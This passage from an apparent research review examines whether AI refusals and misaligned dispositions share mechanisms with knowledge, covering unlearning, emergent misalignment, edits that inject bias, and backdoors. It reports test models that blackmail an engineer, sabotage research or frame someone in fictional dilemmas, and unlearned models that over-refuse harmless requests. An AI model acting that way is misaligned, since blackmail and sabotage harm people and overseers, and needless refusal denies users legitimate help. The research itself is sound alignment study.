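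| Medical and legal | 45.8 → 39.6 | 45.8 → 16.7 | 41.7 → 41.7 | 41.7 → 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 → 28.0 | 28.0 → 9.5 | 32.0 → 32.0 | 32.0 → 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 → 23.7 | 22.8 → 16.7 | 35.0 → 24.6 | 35.0 → 7.0 |

This experiment tested for damage in both directions, which research on facts rarely does, and the damage was very unequal. When safety was the target, cybersecurity refusals fell by as many points as safety refusals. When cybersecurity was the target, safety refusals fell by about half as many points as cybersecurity refusals in Mistral (30 against 61) and by less than a tenth as many in Qwen (7 against 83). The Qwen figures are harder to interpret because unlearning could change all of its weights when the target was safety, but only small added modules when the target was cybersecurity. Mistral had the same type of training for both targets.

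Mushtaq and colleagues cite earlier work that found a single direction in a model's activations behind refusals in many domains. Most refusals survived when unlearning targeted cybersecurity, but all of them should have declined together if this direction were the only thing involved. A model may recognise each kind of harm separately and then pass the result to a common mechanism for refusing, so unlearning could disrupt either the recognition of one harm or the common mechanism. A simpler explanation is that the safety category covered more kinds of request than cybersecurity, so the training was broader.

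The researchers also looked for signs of this overlap before unlearning. For each target, they found the main direction along which the model's layer 5 activations varied across 200 prompts, then compared it with the activations for prompts from other domains. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations for safety prompts, while the safety direction was similar to those for prompts from every domain. This matches where refusals declined, but two targets provide only a weak test of whether similarity predicts the declines. Prompts can also be similar in subject or wording without using the same refusal mechanism.

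Further results suggest that the refusals can be separated. When Mushtaq and colleagues also trained Mistral on refusals from the other domains, its cybersecurity refusals recovered to 69.5%, but its bias refusals reached only 56.5%. Fine-tuning with the same kind of protection kept bias refusals at 96.0%, almost the original level, even though it reduced safety refusals more than unlearning did. The incomplete recovery with unlearning was thus at least partly due to the method. But fine-tuning also raised cybersecurity refusals from the original 67% to 99%, so the extra examples had taught the model new refusals as well as preserving old ones.

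### Emergent misalignment

The term "emergent misalignment" comes from Betley et al. (2025), who found that fine-tuning models to write insecure code also made them give malicious answers to unrelated prompts. Later studies produced similar effects with bad medical and legal advice. Mushtaq and colleagues apply the term to their own result, but they measured only refusals. A model that refuses fewer harmful requests does not necessarily give malicious answers to harmless ones.

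*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment from narrow fine-tuning spreads widely but unevenly across test questions. A model's activations on those questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer to each would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted activations in similar ways on training and test prompts. The shifts were more similar where the two sets of prompts had more similar activations, at least at the last token of the prompt. This resembles the finding that edits spread between facts the model represents similarly.

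Shone and Dunlap's neuron study, which also examined unlearned models, offers a possible explanation. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, using models deliberately given flaws. These included backdoors, emergent misalignment and traits acquired through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already formed in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text.

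Narrow training could have broad effects if it reuses neurons formed during pretraining. Suppose one of these neurons makes hostile language more likely when a story has a villain. If training on bad advice makes that neuron more active everywhere, the model may also become hostile in answers about cooking. But reuse doesn't show that two dispositions depend on the same neurons, because each could reuse a different set. To test whether they share neurons, researchers could train copies of a model on different kinds of bad behavior, compare which neurons change, and check whether the overlap predicts how much training on one behavior also produces the others.

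Some apparent evidence of a shared mechanism has proved fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models to become misaligned and then aligned again. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but both the misalignment and the realignment depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little retraining restores good behavior, but most of this effect disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. Others had taken sudden changes in the weights added by fine-tuning as an internal sign of misalignment, but these did not consistently match changes in behavior.

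### Good behavior often stays narrow

If bad behavior can spread from narrow training, good behavior might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on older Claude models at Anthropic. Their main tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goal. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved.

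| Training examples | Tokens (millions) | Misbehavior (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its values | 30 | 3 |
| More of the same | 85 | 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

Training on cases like the test reduced the misbehavior that the test measured but did not improve the results of separate automated audits. The model trained on the advice examples did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behavior, even though in those examples the user faced the dilemma and the AI took no action. The difference also appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included cases like the test, almost never committed blackmail when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which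 had not trained on such cases.

If one mechanism controlled all of these behaviors, suppressing blackmail should have reduced the others too. Training on similar dilemmas may instead have taught the model to recognize a familiar kind of scenario, much as unlearning can block access to knowledge when a certain kind of text appears. Training on reasons could change something the model uses in more situations. But the advice examples also differed in quality. Claude Sonnet 4 had rewritten every answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%, so advice about dilemmas was not enough by itself.

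The results also depended on which character the model thought it was playing. In one test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then reverts to expectations about AI learned in pretraining, partly from science fiction. If so, the safety training changed how the model plays Claude more than how it behaves in general.

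Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This doesn't directly contradict the research on emergent misalignment, because researchers apply different standards to the two kinds of training. They call the effect of narrow training broad if it makes a model give malicious answers to 20% of unrelated questions, but they would probably say that alignment training had generalized poorly if it prevented 20% of unrelated failures.

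Removing the examples that show a bad trait doesn't reliably remove the trait either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, here written by a teacher model. They examined three traits of a Gemini model: expressing negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived test. Replacing the teacher's answers to some small sets of prompts with another model's answers removed the confusion about dates and the blackmail, but leaving those prompts out did not.

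The remaining examples apparently also carried the traits without visibly showing them. The traits may depend on the same mechanisms as ordinary features of the teacher's style, or some examples may show them too mildly for a filter to detect. Data filtering has worked better for knowledge, at least in biology.

There is moderate evidence that different kinds of refusal share mechanisms, but only weak evidence that dispositions in general do. Much of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, which can teach a new behavior while changing an old one. Only the studies of harmful answers and refusals used unlearning, and Safe Unlearning also included refusal training.

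### Can one fact change a disposition?

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, come closest to testing whether a single edit can change a disposition. They edited Llama 3 8B to associate a stereotype with a group, for example by making "female" the answer to a question about the gender of a poor performer in math. They made the edits with ROME, by fine-tuning one layer, or by adding a statement to the prompt. They measured bias with questions about passages that mention two people but don't say which of them the question describes. The unbiased answer is "unknown", and picking one of the groups counts as biased.

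A single gender-biased edit made with ROME raised the bias score for gender and for most other categories, including race, religion and sexual orientation. Fine-tuning on a single biased sentence also raised scores across categories, but putting the sentence in the prompt had much less effect. Chen and colleagues averaged the results over five randomly chosen sentences for each type of bias. They conclude that one biased edit can make a model less fair in general.

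However, the spread may reflect a greater tendency to give definite answers more than it reflects prejudice. These edits replace "unknown" with an answer that names a group. A model that learned to choose a definite answer more often would get a higher bias score in every category, even if it had become no more prejudiced about race or religion. A useful control would make the same edit with "male" as the new answer. If stereotyped answers about other groups increased just as much, the original stereotype would not explain the spread.

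Zhang and colleagues tested the reverse effect, whether changing a disposition also changes knowledge. After Safe Unlearning, they asked the models 100 harmless questions related to the harmful answers in the forget set, such as how cash machines work or what legal uses a VPN has. Llama still gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of them, and Mistral to 99%. Changing how the models responded to crime therefore did little damage to related knowledge, at least for fairly basic questions. But Llama did become more cautious, refusing 29.6% of harmless requests written to sound dangerous, up from 4.0%. With circuit breaking, the figure was only 5.2%, so this side effect depended on the method.

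Fine-tuning gives better evidence that knowledge can affect dispositions. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The best combination lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not describe the test. The experimental models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. But some models received more of this training than others, and the training could have improved recall and behavior separately.

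Knowledge and disposition were also separable in these experiments. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Reinforcement learning improved their factual recall of the constitution without improving their scores on open-ended questions about values. In a separate experiment, training on stories alone reduced misbehavior, so a model doesn't need to learn facts about the constitution to behave better.

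Even if learning a fact changes a model's behavior, the fact and the behavior need not have overlapping storage. The model could retrieve a fact about how Claude should act and use it to choose an answer, just as it could use Rome's location to work out which country the Colosseum is in. The evidence that dispositions share mechanisms with specific knowledge is therefore weak, and the only editing study among these results may have measured a change in the form of answers.

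### Changing behavior without losing ability

Refusals and harmful answers can change a lot while general ability stays nearly the same. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Safe Unlearning lowered Llama's MMLU score from 67.8% to 67.4% and Mistral's from 59.7% to 58.9%. Mushtaq and colleagues also report small changes for unlearning, but they had chosen versions of each model that lost less than 3% on five MMLU subjects, so their results don't show that the training usually preserves ability.

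Alignment can also improve without a loss of capability. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as privacy violations, one at a time. For each kind, it found a fix that improved the target benchmarks without reducing the model's capabilities. This is evidence that these dispositions don't closely share mechanisms with general capability. But better scores on the target benchmarks don't guarantee better behavior elsewhere, as the training on fictional dilemmas showed.

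Dispositions do, however, share some neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that about 5% of neurons account for most of a model's safety behavior. Copying these neurons' activations from a safer model into a less safe one restored more than 90% of the safety performance without affecting general ability. The neurons most important for safety overlapped heavily with those most important for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness needed different activation patterns.

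The difference in patterns matters because two dispositions can share neurons without interfering, so a count of shared neurons isn't enough to predict how an edit to one will affect the other. Suppose safety uses two neurons in the pattern (1, 1) and helpfulness uses the same two in the pattern (1, −1). The dot product is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so by the simple version of the ROME formula, an edit to one would leave the other unchanged. If helpfulness had the pattern (1, 0) instead, half of a correction to safety would carry over to it.

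Researchers also disagree about where safety behavior is located. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* places it in less than 1% of a model's parameters, mostly in the attention layers, and finds different safety neurons for different languages. If so, changing refusals in English might not change them in another language, just as edits to facts often don't carry over. The two studies identified the neurons differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

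Refusal may depend on general ability more than the reverse. A model has to understand a request to recognise that it is dangerous, but it can solve an equation without deciding whether to refuse. If so, damage to general ability should weaken a model's judgment about what to refuse, while changing what it refuses could leave most of its abilities intact. The collapse of Llama 3 8B after thousands of AlphaEdit edits fits this pattern, since its judgment of unsafe requests declined along with its general knowledge. But a general breakdown would have the same effect, so the result doesn't identify a specific mechanism that the two share.
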